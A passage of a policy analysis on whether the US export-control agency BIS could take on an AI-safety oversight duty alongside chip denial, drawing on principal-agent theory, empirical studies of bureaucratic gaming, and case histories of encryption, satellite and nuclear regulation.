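In the g = 0.5 case, Congress could keep safety effort at 2.67 by raising S from 6 to 8 as D rises from 8 to 12. But it would need a way to measure how much safety work the official had done. Suppose it has none, and S = 6 reflects only the satisfaction that officials take in the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution, Congress should then reward denial at less than its value. If Congress values a unit of denial at 10 and a unit of safety at 8, and can measure denial perfectly, the best reward for denial is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. The official then does 4 units of each. With g = −0.5, the best reward is 14, which is more than the value of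 denial, because rewarding denial also encourages safety work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that in an extreme case it is best to pay no bonus. A homeowner may want a builder to be both careful and punctual but be able to measure only punctuality. If every hour spent on one is an hour not spent on the other, and carelessness would make the job worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it. A fixed civil-service salary might therefore protect a safety goal better than a bonus for each smuggling case.

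They also explain bureaucratic rules as a substitute for rewards, because an employer who cannot reward the right work can at least forbid some alternatives. Later work gives a reason not to rely on finely tuned rewards. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, found that effort can become too concentrated on some tasks and that the best reward schemes are generally "fragile", or sensitive to small changes.

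### Which tasks help each other

Chip tracking probably has a negative g, because once an official has found a large cluster in Malaysia and identified its owner, checking whether someone is using it for a risky training run takes less effort. Customer checks are similar, at least where the supplier's records cover all customers and not only those from restricted countries.

For licensing staff, however, g is positive, because an officer with 40 open applications who spends a day reading a developer's test results has one day less for the applications. Hiring could reduce the conflict, but only if the new staff can do the work that is understaffed. A new engineer who evaluates models, for example, does not give an officer more time to trace the owners of a shell company.

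Wanting domestic firms to win could also make g positive. An official who has spent years keeping Chinese developers behind may find it painful to hold back their American rival. That reluctance would make safety work harder for the official, even though it takes no time.

These signs come from reasoning about the work, not from measurement, and a single job could have both. They also describe the burden on the official, not the country's interests. Slowing an American developer might weaken the denial policy, which affects how much safety work Congress should want. In the model, this risk changes what officials do only if they share the concern or Congress changes their rewards.

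### Careers and missions

Most officials' career prospects depend more on their reputation than on formal rewards. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) gives several reasons why formal rewards are weak in the public sector. Agencies have many goals, some hard to measure, and nobody has settled how much each one counts. Often there is no similar agency to compare them with. Officials still work hard, partly because they hope to impress the people who might promote or hire them.

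Tirole, building on an earlier model by Holmstrom, supposes that an official's result equals ability multiplied by effort. Observers see the result, guess the effort and work out the ability. If they expect no effort on a task, they learn nothing about ability from its result and ignore it, so the official has no reason to work on it. If they expect effort, they take a poor result as a sign of low ability, which gives the official a reason to work. Either expectation therefore proves right.

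A small calculation shows how the second case sustains itself. Let average ability be 1 and the cost of effort e be ½e², and let the official value future rewards at 81% of present ones. If observers expect effort E, the official's future reward is worth 0.81 × e/E on average, and the best choice is e = 0.81/E. In equilibrium observers guess correctly, so e = E. This gives e² = 0.81 and e = 0.9, whereas the official would make no effort if nobody were watching the task.

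Officials with two tasks may concentrate on either one or divide their effort. In one of Tirole's examples, dividing effort is unstable because an official with even a slight private preference for one task puts all their effort into it. Dividing effort works better when observers accept only success at both tasks as proof of high ability. If success at one is enough, concentrating on one task is safer.

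*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) develops this into a model of missions. In the model, officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is really pursuing. Tirole's earlier paper explains why. Observers who don't know what an official was trying to do give less credit for a success and less blame for a failure. BIS staff might therefore work less hard if told to balance denial and safety than if given one clear mission.

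But officials may focus on the wrong goal. Seized shipments are better evidence of officials' skill than accident-free years are, so observers would tend to judge BIS officials by their denial work. The officials would then concentrate on that work, even if they would all have preferred a balance. Tirole adds that a small immediate reward, such as less trouble from Congress, can tip an agency toward one mission.

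Officials' incentives also depend on whom they want to impress. Tirole notes that at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, lawyers stress the legal side of a case and economists the economic side. Each group may be trying to impress its own profession. If BIS hired people who wanted the respect of other AI evaluators, they would have a career reason to do safety work well. Dewatripont and colleagues likewise found that professionalization gives an agency a sense of mission and that specialization strengthens officials' incentives.

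Wilson attributed agencies' habit of turning down new work largely to culture. Tirole conjectures that they do it because people who don't know whether they would be good at a task have little to gain from being judged on it. A licensing officer with no training in machine learning could reasonably see reviewing a developer's safety tests this way.

This approach often allows several outcomes from the same starting point, which is its weakness. It can explain why BIS might settle on denial, but with different observers it could equally explain why BIS chose safety or helping exporters.

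### One agency or two

*A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting 2002) analyzes when a legislature should give two tasks to one agency. In the model, each task either succeeds or fails, and spending more on a task raises its chance of success. The legislature sets the budget but cannot see how an agency with both tasks divides it between them. Once the results are known, the legislature can give rewards, such as lighter oversight or a better budget next year.

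If the legislature cannot offer such rewards, it never gains by combining the tasks. If it can, the better choice depends on what the agency wants. When the agency wants more done on either task than the legislature does, the legislature should generally split the tasks, because a combined agency would move money to its favorite, which separate agencies with fixed budgets cannot do. When the agency wants less done on both tasks than the legislature does, the legislature should combine them and pay a bonus for succeeding at both.

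The bonus works because better work on one task makes work on the other more worthwhile. Suppose the bonus is worth 10, and the agency can raise its chance of success at denial by 10 percentage points. If safety has a 50% chance of success, this adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the expected bonus. If safety has an 80% chance, it adds 0.8.

Ting's main example is close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops. The US Air Force has preferred to strike targets farther from the fighting. If it ran all military aircraft, it would probably divert resources to those strikes, so Ting thinks it makes sense to let the Army and Marines keep their own aircraft.

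If BIS wants denial more than Congress does but has little enthusiasm for safety, it resembles the Air Force in this example, and Congress should assign safety to another agency. If the promotion goal makes BIS reluctant to restrict anyone, it may want less denial and less safety than Congress does, and combining the tasks looks better. Bessent's complaint about the delay in listing Megaspeed, if fair, suggests that Commerce was reluctant in at least one denial case.

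In practice, though, a bonus for succeeding at both tasks would mainly reward success at denial. Most years would pass without a serious accident even under poor oversight, so Congress would usually record a success at safety even if BIS had done almost nothing to achieve it.

An agency could also split the work internally. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two equally able workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker rewards. At BIS, smuggling investigations and model evaluations would go to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that employers cannot always separate tasks so neatly, and that their model leaves out tasks that help each other. Ting also assumes that combining tasks saves no money. If two agencies each had to build a register of the world's large chip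 clusters, the waste could outweigh the gain in control.

### What the models leave out

In the career models, professional norms matter only because colleagues' opinions affect an official's prospects. An evaluator might also refuse to approve a weak test simply because approving it would be dishonest. We can represent that conviction in the worked example as a larger S, but the model does not explain where it comes from or how years in an agency might weaken it.

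None of these models includes judicial review of agency actions. A court can make an agency redo work it would rather skip, whatever the agency's incentives. Leaving courts out matters less for BIS, though, because BIS is exempt from most judicial review.

Ting's model leaves out the president too, except as an influence on what the agency wants, and Ting suggests adding the president as a separate player in future work. Ting also has to assume that the legislature keeps its promises about rewards, although no court would enforce them. A president can change the rewards for both tasks in a day, or override them. If a presidential order forbids BIS to delay American developers, officials cannot make one wait for more tests, however large the reward for safety.

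## What statistical and experimental studies have measured

The incentive models predict that officials will neglect work nobody can measure when someone rewards them for other work, unless doing one kind of work helps with the other. BIS has never had a duty to prevent careless AI training, so researchers could not have tested the prediction there. They have tested parts of it in schools, hospitals, job-training offices and village health services, where they could count what public employees did and sometimes see what happened to the people those employees served.

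### Judging officials by a number

*Goal Displacement* (Bohte and Meier, 2000) uses Texas schools to study what motivates organizations to cheat. When the state judges a school by its exam results, the school can improve them by teaching better or by keeping its weakest pupils out of the exam. This temptation to cheat is common in government, where people often judge agencies by outputs such as inspections or solved criminal cases because outcomes are harder to see.

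*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that strategic reporting of performance figures harmed the true goal of a large government organization. For example, a job-training office judged by the share of its former trainees who have jobs could keep unemployed trainees on its books until they find work and only then record their training as finished. The figures would mislead, but the trainees might be no worse off. The study examined whether this sort of reporting only changes the figures or also takes staff time away from useful work.

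Officials usually hide such behavior, which makes it hard to prove. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose checking whether the correlation between a measure and the true goal weakens once the measure is rewarded. Before then, the measure may follow the goal fairly closely, since offices that train people well also tend to place more of them in jobs. The correlation should weaken if staff respond to the reward by finding other ways to raise the number. Their data from a public-sector organization were consistent with this.

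The same test could in principle reveal gaming in smuggling cases at BIS. If promotion came to depend on the number of seizures, investigators might pursue many small parcels instead of one large network, and the count would become a worse measure of how many chips reached China. But the test requires a separate estimate of progress toward the true goal. Intelligence agencies might provide a rough estimate of the number of chips in China, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the accidents that careful oversight prevented.

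Rewards can also direct attention to work that officials have neglected. Case workers who want good results may prefer clients who would have found work anyway, a practice called cream-skimming. In *Curbing Creamskimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke studied a large federal job-training program that changed its rewards for enrolling different groups. When the reward for a group rose, case workers enrolled more of its members, including people with weaker prospects, but they could still favor the easiest cases within the group. A target for the number of American developers that BIS reviews would probably produce more reviews, but officials might begin with the developers least likely to cause trouble.

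### Waiting times in English hospitals

The best-documented case against the pessimistic prediction comes from the English National Health Service. In 2000 the government announced that by March 2001 no patient should wait more than 18 months for non-emergency admission, and it then lowered the limit in steps to six months by December 2005. It published each hospital's results and could dismiss managers whose hospitals did badly. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, we would expect hospitals to put less effort into the many duties the government was not measuring.

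Scotland shared England's health policy until 1999 and did not adopt the new regime. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) therefore compares the change in England after 2000 with the change in Scotland over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally in both countries.

Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by about 13 days. The 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, fell by 55 days. Relative to Scotland, English hospitals admitted 11% more non-emergency patients, without admitting fewer emergency patients or sending people home sooner. The share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 2.1 percentage points, a large change given an average of 15.8%.

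Most of the 13-day reduction came from waits growing longer in Scotland. After allowing for a trend common to both countries, the estimates imply that the average Scottish wait grew by about 12 days and the average English wait fell by less than one. The targets therefore achieved the full reduction only if English waits would otherwise have grown as Scottish ones did. This is plausible, because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path. Comparisons among English hospitals also suggest that the targets had an effect. Hospitals with more patients close to the limit admitted more people, and those under heavy pressure admitted about 400 more a quarter than those under light pressure.

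Managers did manipulate the lists to some extent. Hospitals could suspend patients from the list, officially because the patients were not ready for treatment, or remove them. In both cases, the patients stopped counting toward the target. When the share of patients at risk of breaching the limit rose by one percentage point, suspensions rose by about 2% and removals by nearly 3%.

Propper and colleagues found no sign that this harmed the patients whom hospitals treated. But they acknowledge that hospitals treated suspended patients later than they otherwise would have, and may not have treated removed patients at all. Their measures of quality would miss most of that harm. So the study is good evidence that hospitals did not neglect emergency patients, but much weaker evidence about the people who left the list.

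A study of another English target, that emergency departments deal with patients within four hours, found similarly mixed results. According to its abstract, quoted in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018), the policy cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes but distorted some medical decisions, as doctors admitted more people to expensive hospital beds. Yet mortality fell by 14%, which the researchers thought was likely due to the shorter waits.

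A crude target helped here because speed is close to what emergency patients need. BIS also works to deadlines, but deciding a license application quickly does not weaken a foreign army or make an AI model safer.

Propper and colleagues suggest several reasons the waiting-time policy worked. Most people agreed that long waits were a problem, so the target may have given staff a mission they already believed in. The government also announced the targets years in advance, which gave hospitals time to reorganize, and gave them more money. BIS could receive money and advance notice for a safety goal, but agreement would be harder to get while its promotion goal gave officials a reason to favor the companies they were supposed to restrain.

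### Agencies with conflicting goals

An agency with both a safety goal and a promotion goal would have to both help and restrain American developers, a more direct conflict than between treating waiting patients and treating emergencies, which are both ways of caring for the sick. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) is the closest study of such a conflict. In a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff at agencies with more programs were also less sure how their work contributed to the agency's goals.

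The usual remedies also had drawbacks. Putting some goals ahead of others can lead an agency to neglect the rest, and separating conflicting missions within the agency can cause coordination failures.

This comparison does not prove that adding a program makes an agency perform worse. Congress may give more programs to agencies with harder problems, which might struggle even with a single program. The explanation about conflicting relationships is more useful for BIS than the number of programs, because it suggests that a new duty toward the same companies would do more damage than an unrelated one.

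Unclear goals are a related problem. In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) observed that people often say government goals are ambiguous and that this matters, but few researchers had measured the ambiguity. Chun and Rainey measured several kinds of goal ambiguity and studied their relation to performance.

Jung and Rainey (2011), in *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies*, used the White House budget office's assessments of federal programs to measure how ambiguous agencies' goals were. They compared this measure with a 2005 survey that asked federal employees whether duty motivated them to do a good job. Employees in agencies with more ambiguous goals were less likely to report this motivation. Because the data came from separate sources, unhappy employees could not have created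 the result by describing their agency's goals as vague. But the result is a correlation, and it doesn't show whether ambiguous goals affect how well employees work.

This result fits the prediction by Dewatripont and colleagues that fuzzy missions weaken officials' incentives, but it doesn't show which goal an official would neglect. Showing that requires evidence from within a single agency whose goals have unequal standing.

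Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that agencies systematically underperform on a secondary goal when it is hard to measure and interferes with the primary one. This can happen even if no industry has captured the agency. His article is a legal argument based on theory and cases, not a statistical test. His main case is the US Forest Service, which must provide timber, recreation and wildlife protection, and which some observers have accused of putting timber first.

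An agency could in theory stop neglecting a goal by finding a better way to measure it. Biber thinks it often won't, because its history and the professional outlook of its staff make this difficult, and because it needs a clear mission to recruit committed people. BIS oversight of frontier training would meet both of his conditions whenever it delayed an American developer, while a register of large chip clusters would meet neither.

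Even ordinary management choices can favor one goal over another. *The Many Faces of Span of Control* examined how many subordinates each manager had in nearly 600 public bureaucracies. It found some evidence that changes designed to improve performance on one goal may hinder performance on others. A bureau might organize its staff to process applications well and unintentionally make careful technical review harder.

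### Pay, mission and the extra task

Comparisons between agencies cannot show whether the goals caused the difference in performance. Random assignment avoids this problem. Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, ran an experiment with the government in Haripur, a district in Pakistan, that included all 710 of the district's community health workers. These women visit households to advise mothers and examine children, and had been in the job for 15 years on average. They have secure posts and fixed salaries, and their managers rarely check their work.

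One group could earn a bonus for each household they visited beyond their usual number, up to 2.9% of their salary. Another attended three monthly sessions where they watched a video of the district's health officer describing the program's mission and then discussed it. A third group received both, and a control group received neither. Another group was trained in basic skills but did not discuss the mission. Its visits did not increase significantly, so the effect of the mission sessions probably did not come from attending meetings.

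Each month, survey staff asked ten households in every worker's area whether the worker had visited and what she had done. Each treated group's figure below is the control group's figure plus the estimated effect. The last column is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the first two columns and assuming that workers visited pregnant women as often as anyone else.

| Group | Households visited in a month | Pregnant women checked, if visited | Households screened for tuberculosis, if visited | Pregnant women checked, visited or not |
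|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 35.3% | 35.9% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Mission | 41.0% | 41.9% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| Bonus | 45.0% | 36.6% | 36.0% | 16.5% |
| Both | 42.4% | 41.5% | 40.5% | 17.6% |

The bonus produced the most visits but had no significant effect on what workers did during them. Workers checked about the same share of the pregnant women they saw, so by making more visits they probably carried out more of these unpaid checks in total. The paid task helped the unpaid one because a worker has to visit a woman before she can check her. Chip tracking might help safety work at BIS in the same way.

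Workers who received both the mission sessions and the bonus made fewer visits than those who received only the bonus. Khan attributes this to the time they spent on other tasks. A supervisor who looked only at the number of visits would have concluded that the mission sessions made the bonus less effective. Similarly, if BIS officers took a safety duty seriously, the first effect Congress noticed might be slower licensing.

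Tuberculosis screening is the closest thing to a secondary duty in the experiment. Another division of the health department was responsible for it and had asked the health workers to help. The mission sessions increased screening by five percentage points, while the bonus had no effect. This suggests that staff with a strong sense of mission do not always neglect work outside it, although Wilson's examples might lead us to expect that they would. But screening a family for tuberculosis fits easily into a mission of protecting mothers and children from disease. A licensing officer who sees the job as keeping America ahead of China would find it harder to fit in an order to slow an American company.

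Khan reported in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 that the mission training improved the visits, the other tasks and children's health.

The health workers had little reason to disagree with their mission. In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) tested how such disagreement affects people's work. They surveyed students about their politics before the 2012 US presidential election and, weeks later, randomly assigned them to prepare letters to voters for either Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign. Students working for the candidate they preferred produced 72% more than those working for his opponent.

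Most of that gap came from the mismatched students. They produced 43% less than students who did not care much about either candidate, while the matched students produced roughly a quarter more. Paying 50 cents or a dollar for each letter raised the output of matched students by 13% and that of mismatched students by 86%.

An agency can apparently pay people who dislike its mission to work hard, provided it can count what they produce. A count of safety reviews reveals little, so BIS's choice of reviewers would matter more. The 43% figure probably overstates the danger, since few licensing officers would object to AI safety as strongly as a committed Democrat objects to helping a Republican win.

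Leaders' convictions may also affect how hard their staff work. *What drives motivated agents* tested whether people work harder because they support a mission or because the person they work for has chosen the same one. It found that people were motivated mostly by whether that person shared their mission. Safety specialists at BIS might therefore lose some motivation under a bureau head who saw their work as an obstacle, even if their duties and salaries stayed the same.

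### From these studies to BIS

None of these studies tests what happens when an export-control agency receives a second goal that conflicts with its first. The evidence on political control comes from federal procurement officers. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021) compared the same officers' contracts under presidents of their own party and presidents of the other party. Under presidents of the other party, cost overruns were higher by 8% of the average overrun. If the average overrun were $100,000, these officers' contracts would run about $108,000 over budget.

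In the version published in 2023, Spenkuch and colleagues also report longer delays and find evidence that misaligned officers are less motivated to pursue their organization's mission. The effect is modest. It suggests that officials who opposed an order to pursue safety, or to stop pursuing it, would put slightly less effort into carrying it out, but not that career officials routinely defeat a president they disagree with. Measuring this required many contracts with known costs and dates, and BIS licenses have no equivalent of a cost overrun.

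Secrecy also makes gaming harder to detect. Khan's survey staff could ask villagers whether a health worker had come, and Propper and colleagues could match hospital records with deaths. Export licensing is harder to check because license files are confidential and the companies that know most about a case often have a reason to keep quiet. BIS officials could therefore neglect a safety duty for years without anyone outside the government being able to prove it.

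The bureau's size would also make effects hard to measure. Khan had 710 people to divide into groups, all doing the same job in separate villages. A small unit of model evaluators would share an office and handle a few very different cases each year, so even a large effect of a new rule or bonus might look like chance. English hospitals also faced one policy that the government announced years ahead and kept, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule was formally in place for less than two years. Officials have less reason to reorganize their work around a goal that the next order may cancel.

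The direction of some results should still carry over to export-control agencies. Public employees respond to what their superiors count, and they do an unrewarded task better when it is part of a rewarded one. Evidence from quite different workplaces supports these findings, and a clear mechanism explains them. The sizes of the effects should not carry over. Neither should Khan's encouraging result for tuberculosis screening, because the new duty there did not conflict with the old one.

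If Congress gave BIS a safety mandate, auditors with access to its files could test for displacement by comparing how long safety reviews took, and how many evaluators worked on them, before and after each major new rule on China. If evaluators repeatedly moved to China work while safety reviews waited, that would be much more direct evidence than anything we can infer from studies of hospitals or health workers.

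## Case histories: encryption, satellites, nuclear power and the Coast Guard

In each of these four cases, federal officials with an established goal acquired a second one and then faced decisions in which they could not fully serve both. Their agencies left detailed records of what they did. Encryption is the closest case to AI chips, because an export control changed what Americans could buy at home.

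### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the work for an eavesdropper who has to try every possible key. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications, so it had reason to want foreigners to use weak encryption or none. It also protects the US government's communications. *Under the Radar* (Landau 2014) traces how this protective work came to include private companies. In the early 1970s, a government study found that Soviet agents were learning a great deal by intercepting defense contractors' calls as they passed between microwave towers. In 1984, President Reagan put the Defense Department in charge of securing contractors' computer systems as well as its own.

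The two goals conflicted because an encryption product that protected an American bank from spies would also protect a foreign government from NSA. Congress tried to solve this by moving part of the protective work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for security standards in the government's civilian computer systems, with technical advice from NSA.

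NIST had few cryptographers, and in 1989 it agreed to form a working group with NSA, with three members from each agency. NIST wanted a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. RSA was the obvious choice, but it can also be used for encryption, which NSA did not want to spread. After 18 meetings in 13 months, two NIST officials wrote to their director, "We're not getting anywhere; these issues aren't technical, they're policy." NSA eventually proposed its own method, with a key that was at first too short to be secure. Congress had assigned the protective goal to NIST, a separate agency, but NSA could still obstruct it because NIST depended on NSA's expertise.

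#### The 40-bit limit

Export licensing gave NSA a more powerful tool. The State Department treated most encryption products as munitions, so a company needed approval for each product and customer. State relied on NSA's advice. In 1992 NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits.

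Congress later asked for an independent study of the whole policy. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and described it as most likely a political compromise. Any limit that officials set in bits was also going to become outdated quickly. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried them all in 15 days. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken up to 65,536 times as long, or about 2,750 years. Yet by 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build had found a 56-bit key, because its designers used chips made for the purpose.

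Americans could legally buy encryption of any strength for use in the United States. In practice, many got the weaker export version, because American technology companies made about half their sales abroad and disliked marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions of a product. The National Research Council reported that Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser in the United States with 128-bit keys, but most people downloaded the free version, which had only 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. The council also cited Microsoft, which shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module, but the council expected that many would not.

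The limit even affected products it was not supposed to cover. The government meant to let code that checks users' identities be exported freely. Kerberos, an identity-checking program, also offered encryption as a secondary feature, and most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the code that checked identities, for fear of breaking the rules.

The committee concluded that export controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold in the United States. The FBI supported the controls but told the committee much the same, which makes the finding more credible. The size of the effect is less certain. Few people anywhere used encryption at the time, and the committee thought lack of interest in security was probably part of the reason. It could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100.

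Observers also disagree about whether officials intended the domestic effect. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that the government came to use the controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, and the computer industry wanted looser rules. The National Research Council said only that policy discouraged encryption "whether intentionally or not", though it did report that one purpose of the controls was to let the government monitor and influence commercial encryption. Whatever officials intended, a company that built one product for the whole world would have weakened that product's encryption.

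#### From the 1996 report to the 2000 rules

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, a chip with strong encryption called Clipper. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with a court order could listen in. Landau reports that the proposal drew 320 public comments, almost all negative, and that the Energy Department was among the critics. The FBI bought 9,000 telephones with the chip to start the market, and everyone else bought fewer than 8,000 in total.

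The National Research Council's committee had 16 members, 13 of them with security clearances. It concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, although many critics of the government's policy had expected the committee to side with the government because it included so many former officials. It recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export and relaxing the remaining controls step by step without abolishing them. The cleared members also said that the public could debate the policy sensibly without secret information.

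In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from State's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. His memorandum, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (Clinton, 1996), said that Commerce could control these products without harming national security. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, carried out the change with a rule that GAO's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* dates to December 30. Diffie and Landau report that the staff moved from State to Commerce along with the work. The accompanying order (White House, 1996) also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a role in reviewing licenses, alongside State, Defense, Energy and the government's arms control agency. Both arrangements were reasons to doubt that Commerce would loosen the controls at once, despite its goal of promoting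 exports.

The rules of the next two years reflected what the police wanted. Companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely in 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop systems from which the authorities could recover keys. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration retreated from this condition in 1998 and relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally. By then customers around the world wanted 128-bit encryption. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. In September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Gore announced that the government would make similar changes by regulation.

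The new rules took effect on January 14, 2000. Key length stopped being a major factor, and companies could export widely sold retail products after a single review that officials were supposed to finish within 30 days. BIS kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment that protects large communications networks, which are NSA's main targets.

Diffie and Landau attribute the change mostly to outside pressure. Online shopping created demand for encryption, and free software made the controls hard to enforce. A federal appeals court had held that one researcher had a free-speech right to publish encryption code, though it later withdrew the opinion. The Defense Department also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which it could not do if the software was insecure.

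Landau adds that NSA itself changed its mind. It feared that Congress would pass a law too broad for it to accept, and preferred regulations that the administration could write carefully. Stronger encryption and fiber-optic cables were already making interception harder, so NSA wanted money to break into computer networks instead, and conceding on exports helped it bargain for that money. This fits Halperin's view that officials accept unwelcome work more readily when it brings in money for the work they prefer. The FBI still opposed looser rules. Landau wrote one of these accounts and cowrote the other, so they are not independent, but the sequence of events in 1999 supports both.

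A change of personnel also mattered. In September 1997 Brian Snow, from the side of NSA that protects communications, became joint head of the NSA-NIST working group. Officials from the interception side had previously held that post. Under Snow the group supported an open international competition for a new encryption standard. NIST chose a Belgian design, and the Commerce Secretary approved it in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks.

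#### What the old rules left behind

NSA later pursued its interception goal less visibly. In 2006 NIST recommended a method for generating random numbers, which encryption systems need to make keys. Two researchers at Microsoft soon showed that anyone who knew how two of the method's constants were related could predict the numbers. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described how NSA had steered a standard through NIST, and NIST then advised against the method. NSA has never admitted that it knew the relation, but Landau considers the evidence strong. A later proposal made the flaw easier to exploit, and she notes that its main author seems to have been a technical director on the protective side of NSA.

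The export limits also did direct technical damage. Under the 1992 conditions, a product with 40-bit encryption could use a public key of at most 512 bits to set up the secret key shared by two computers. Engineers built this "export-grade" mode into the software that secures web connections, and much of that software still included it 15 years after the limits ended. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could tell the server that the browser wanted export-grade encryption. The server would send back a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted even though they hadn't requested it. The attacker could then work out the private key and read or alter the traffic.

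This happened less than two weeks before an election in the Australian state of New South Wales, where people could vote online. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) found that an outside server connected to the voting system still accepted export-grade keys. The server changed its key about once an hour, so an attacker would have needed faster methods than the simple ones the researchers had. A related attack, Logjam, used export-grade settings in a different method of agreeing on keys. *The problem of popular primes* (Bokslag, 2016) explains it step by step. Researchers were still checking websites for both weaknesses in 2026 (*Mind the Gap*, 2026).

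Programming mistakes also contributed to FREAK, since browsers accepted weak keys they had not requested. But those keys existed only because the export rules had created a market for them. The people at risk in 2015 included Americans and citizens of allied countries, whom the rules were never meant to expose.

The encryption case shows that a licensing system can change products at home without any legal power over them. It is weaker evidence that such a system would make products safer. The protective goal made progress when its own specialists took part in decisions and when Congress threatened to act, while the move from State to Commerce had little effect by itself. The computer industry also supported the goal, because companies wanted to sell the stronger products. AI developers, in contrast, would usually oppose a duty to prevent careless training.

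### Commercial satellites

With satellites, the goal of promoting exports conflicted with the goal of denying technology to China. American companies built most of the world's communications satellites in the 1990s and wanted to launch some of them on cheap Chinese rockets. Commerce already licensed many of these satellites, and in 1996 the Clinton administration moved the rest there from State. Export officials therefore had to help the companies sell satellites while preventing them from teaching China how to build better rockets, which have much in common with long-range missiles.

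Commerce did not always balance the goals. After a Chinese rocket carrying a Hughes satellite failed in 1995, a Commerce official approved the release of the company's analysis to China without consulting experts at Defense or State. Another Chinese rocket crashed in February 1996, destroying a Space Systems/Loral satellite. Engineers from Loral and Hughes reviewed the Chinese investigation, and their comments reached China without a license. A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that such help could make Chinese missiles more reliable. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the government's charges, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, paid $32 million.

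Congress acted before the Cox committee had finished. Section 1513 of the defense authorization law for fiscal 1999 put all commercial satellites and their parts back on State's munitions list from March 15, 1999. It also took away the president's power to move them off. On the munitions list, even an ordinary American part needed State's approval when a foreign company built it into its own satellite. The transfer mattered far more than the 1996 transfer of encryption because it changed the legal rules as well as the department in charge, and removed the discretion that officials had used.

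American manufacturers lost part of the world market in the following years, and the industry blamed the law. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated in 2012 that satellite makers had lost $21 billion in revenue from 1999 to 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. Government surveys of companies produced much lower figures. A survey published by Commerce and the Air Force in 2007 put lost foreign sales at about $600 million a year from 2003 to 2006. A 2014 BIS survey put them at about $1 billion to $2 billion in total from 2009 to 2012, or $250 million to $500 million a year. The three estimates are not strictly comparable because they cover different years and the survey figures are based on sales that companies knew they had lost.

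None of these estimates isolates the effect of the law. Satellite orders collapsed worldwide after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000, just as the new rules were taking hold, and European manufacturers had also improved. Operators often ordered only about 20 large communications satellites a year, so a single contract could shift a country's market share by five percentage points. The National Research Council's study of encryption had already described the basic problem with such estimates. A customer who avoids American suppliers may never ask them for an offer, and one who chooses a rival rarely gives a single reason.

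Some changes in behavior are easier to attribute to the rules. By the mid-2000s, the French-led company that became Thales Alenia Space was selling satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. The company had no other reason to stop using parts that worked well. China kept some of its launch business and American suppliers lost sales, though the law may have stopped American engineers from giving more advice on rockets.

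In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that many commercial satellites and parts could leave the munitions list without harming national security. The defense authorization law for fiscal 2013 restored the president's power to move them but kept the ban on exports to China, North Korea and countries that sponsor terrorism. Most commercial communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control in November 2014. Congress had tightened the controls less than three years after the 1996 crash, but loosening most of them took more than 15 years.

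### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to make nuclear weapons and develop other uses of atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors. It required the commission to encourage a nuclear power industry, but also to license the plants and protect the public from them. No agency in the other three cases had to protect the public from the companies it was supposed to help.

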